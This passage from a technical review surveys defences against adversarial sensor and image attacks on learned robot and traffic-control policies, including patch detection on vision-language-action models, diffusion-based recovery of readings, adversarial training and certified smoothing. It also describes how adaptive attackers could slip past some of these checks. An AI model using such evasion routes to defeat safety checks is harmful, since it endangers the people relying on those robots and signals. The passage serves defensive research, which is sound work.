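where d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square that should contain the arm. If all the weight lies on the arm, the mismatch is zero. If a patch draws a quarter of the weight to a spot eight squares away, the mismatch is √(0.25 × 64) = 4. Above a threshold, the system hides the squares that contribute most to the mismatch from the rest of the visual encoder.

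Wang and colleagues set the detection threshold without using attack examples. Their detector caught 98% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 94% on π0, with average false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%. In simulation, seven kinds of patch cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less. The defence raised it to between 42% and 75%, compared with 53% to 78% with no patch and no defence. A real arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

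Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacker knew the whole check and trained the patch to keep the mismatch low. With a small penalty on the mismatch, the patch still worked but the check caught it. With a large penalty, the patch escaped detection but did about as little harm as a patch of random noise. The mismatch changes smoothly, unlike a codebook, so missing gradients don't explain why the attack failed. Wang and colleagues tested only one type of patch, on one model and one group of tasks.

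Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch could also get past the check by misleading the model about the object but not the arm, though they expect such patches to transfer less well between tasks. The check also depends on accurate joint readings. An attacker who can rewrite both the camera image and the joint readings might shift the arm by the same amount in each, which would keep the mismatch low. Finally, the check reacts to a camera knocked a few degrees out of place, so an alarm doesn't always mean an attack.

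### Rebuilding traffic counts

*MDRC* applies a similar repair to traffic signals, leaving the controller unchanged. It uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into realistic data in small steps. After a separate detector flags the readings, the model rebuilds the traffic counts from the corrupted readings, the recent past and the previous signal phase. If some sensors have failed, the model keeps the working readings and fills in the others.

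In simulations with traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, the method cut average travel time by 12.75% compared with RobustLight, an earlier defence, when a quarter or half of the sensors failed. Under false readings it cut travel time by 6.77%, and the paper's tables imply that this is also a comparison with RobustLight. The gain over an undefended controller can be much larger. In one Jinan test, the average journey took 521 seconds with no defence, 388 with RobustLight and 286 with the new method.

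Some of the simulated attackers add random noise, and others use the controller's outputs to choose their errors. For the two learned controllers in Jinan and Hangzhou, the new method beat RobustLight in 36 of 40 comparisons under random noise, but in only 17 of 40 under chosen errors. Most of its advantage is therefore against random noise.

*MDRC* calls the attackers who choose their errors adaptive, but they adapt only to the controller, not to the defence. One looks for the readings that most change the controller's output, and the other for readings that minimise the controller's value estimate. Both formulas feed the false readings straight into the controller and leave out the recovery model. Luu and colleagues used the same gray-box test, and denoisers looked useful there too. An attacker who also searched through the recovery model might do considerably more damage, but *MDRC* doesn't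 test one.

#### Imperfect alarms and a real junction

The main simulations rebuild every attacked reading, as if the detector never missed one. An appendix tests imperfect detection with half the sensor data missing. In the first Jinan data set, journeys averaged 704 seconds with no recovery, 485 when the detector found about 60% of the missing channels, and 386 when it found about 80%. They averaged 428 seconds under a fixed timetable, which needs no sensors. In Hangzhou, journeys averaged 496 seconds under the timetable and 536 under the best version of the recovery. The simulated detector never flagged a working sensor, so the harm from false alarms remains unknown.

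The hardware trial used a real junction with four radars, a roadside computer, a server and a commercial signal controller. Over 9.16 hours and 32,389 one-second cycles, the system delivered a decision 99.79% of the time and never recommended a phase outside the approved plan. The recovery model, timed separately, took about 28 milliseconds, and the rest of the processing brought the total to about 38 milliseconds, well within the one-second cycle. In another test, the researchers took an hour of recordings from real detectors, switched off half of the twelve channels and rebuilt them. The trial is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but it provides little evidence about whether the method resists an attacker, because nobody attacked the junction with chosen false readings.

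### Training the policy to resist

A designer can also change the policy itself. Fan and colleagues used their substitute-model attack against policies that other researchers had trained to resist false readings. The table gives the average safety cost (steps with a violation, out of at most 300) at an error limit of 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
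| Practice against attacks that seek high reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Practice against attacks that seek high safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Practice with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty on changes in the command (best of three) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training, in which the policy practises under attack, cut the cost by about a third on CarCircle, but on DroneRun it produced policies that did worse than the undefended one. A tester who used only random errors would have missed the problem, because under them the same CarCircle policies had costs between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the undefended policy.

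Penalising changes in the command, as Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, worked far better. On CarCircle it cut the cost from 96.8 to 0.8. The defence largely held even against an attacker with the policy's own gradients, who raised the cost to 7.5, compared with roughly 100 against the undefended policy.

Without an attack, the defence cut the reward on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues left one penalised policy out of the DroneRun results because it earned almost nothing. Some of the safety may come from caution. On CarRun, another training method produced slower policies that earned between 721 and 794 instead of 853. These policies had no violations at error limits up to 0.10, although they had not been trained to resist attacks. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained policy for each combination of task and defence, so luck in training could explain some of the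 differences.

### Guarantees for every attacker within a budget

The guarantee of a certified defence does not depend on what the attacker knows. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy uses it. The attacker's budget B limits the ℓ2 norm of all the errors in a run taken together, and the attacker can divide this budget among the steps in any way.

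Suppose that, with no attack, the policy reaches some target reward in a share p of noisy runs. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches the target in at least a share

    Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a policy that succeeds in 99% of runs without an attack, the guarantee is:

| Budget B | Guaranteed success |
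|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| σ | 91% |
| 2σ | 63% |
| 3σ | 25% |

The noise helps because an error that is small compared with σ hardly changes the range of noisy readings the policy is likely to receive, so it can't change the policy's behaviour much on average. The proof is hard because an attacker can watch how a run develops and choose later errors accordingly. Kumar and colleagues proved that such an attacker still can't do more damage than the bound allows, which is the same as if the attacker spent the whole budget on the first reading. The proof places no limit on what the attacker knows, so it covers someone who has the policy's parameters and knows about the noise.

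Earlier guarantees required every command to stay the same, and a single exception could make them worthless. Kumar and colleagues instead guarantee a minimum total reward even if some commands change. In the video game Pong, for example, a wrong move matters much less when the ball is far from the paddle. On Pong and CartPole, the reward they could guarantee against any attacker was higher than what undefended policies earned under one practical attack.

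The guarantee does not cover attacks that exceed the budget. In the standard Walker2d tests, the errors over a whole run total about 6.5 in ℓ2 norm. To cover them with B = σ, the designer would have to add noise 6.5 times as large as the normal variation in each reading, and no robot could walk with that. The designer also has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. With 10,000 runs, a standard 95% confidence margin lowers an observed p of 99% to 97.6%, and the guarantee at B = σ falls from 91% to 84%. If those runs are simulated, the guarantee applies to the real machine only as far as the simulation matches it.

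Wang and colleagues, a separate group, report in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the guaranteed reward drops quickly to zero as the budget grows. Policies are usually prepared for smoothing by training them with the same noise, which doesn't directly increase the error they can tolerate. CAMP adds a training term to increase that tolerance directly. To keep training stable, the policy also imitates a second network trained in the ordinary way. CAMP achieved up to twice the guaranteed reward of earlier methods. It works for policies that choose from a list of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to robots with continuous motor commands.

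### What an evaluation should report

For a defence without a proof, a reader needs enough detail to work out which attackers it would stop. An evaluation should report:

- What the attacker can read, change and practise on, with knowledge of the defence listed separately from knowledge of the policy.
- The largest allowed error in metres, radians or vehicles as well as in normalised units. An engineer can then compare it with the sensor's accuracy and with what an intruder could really send.
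- Results for random errors of the same size, to separate a well-aimed attack from a policy that fails under any disturbance.
- The worst result over all attacks, including those that ignore the defence. If the defence blocks gradients, at least one attack should work without them.
- Normal performance, safety violations and early endings, alongside the reward under attack. In Fan and colleagues' DroneCircle tests, early endings held down the total number of violations at large error limits: 94% of flights ended early at a limit of 0.20, compared with 4% at 0.01.
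- Results for several independently trained policies. With rounding on Walker2d, the white-box PA-AD attack left an average reward of 4,019 over Luu and colleagues' five runs, with a standard deviation of 1,558.
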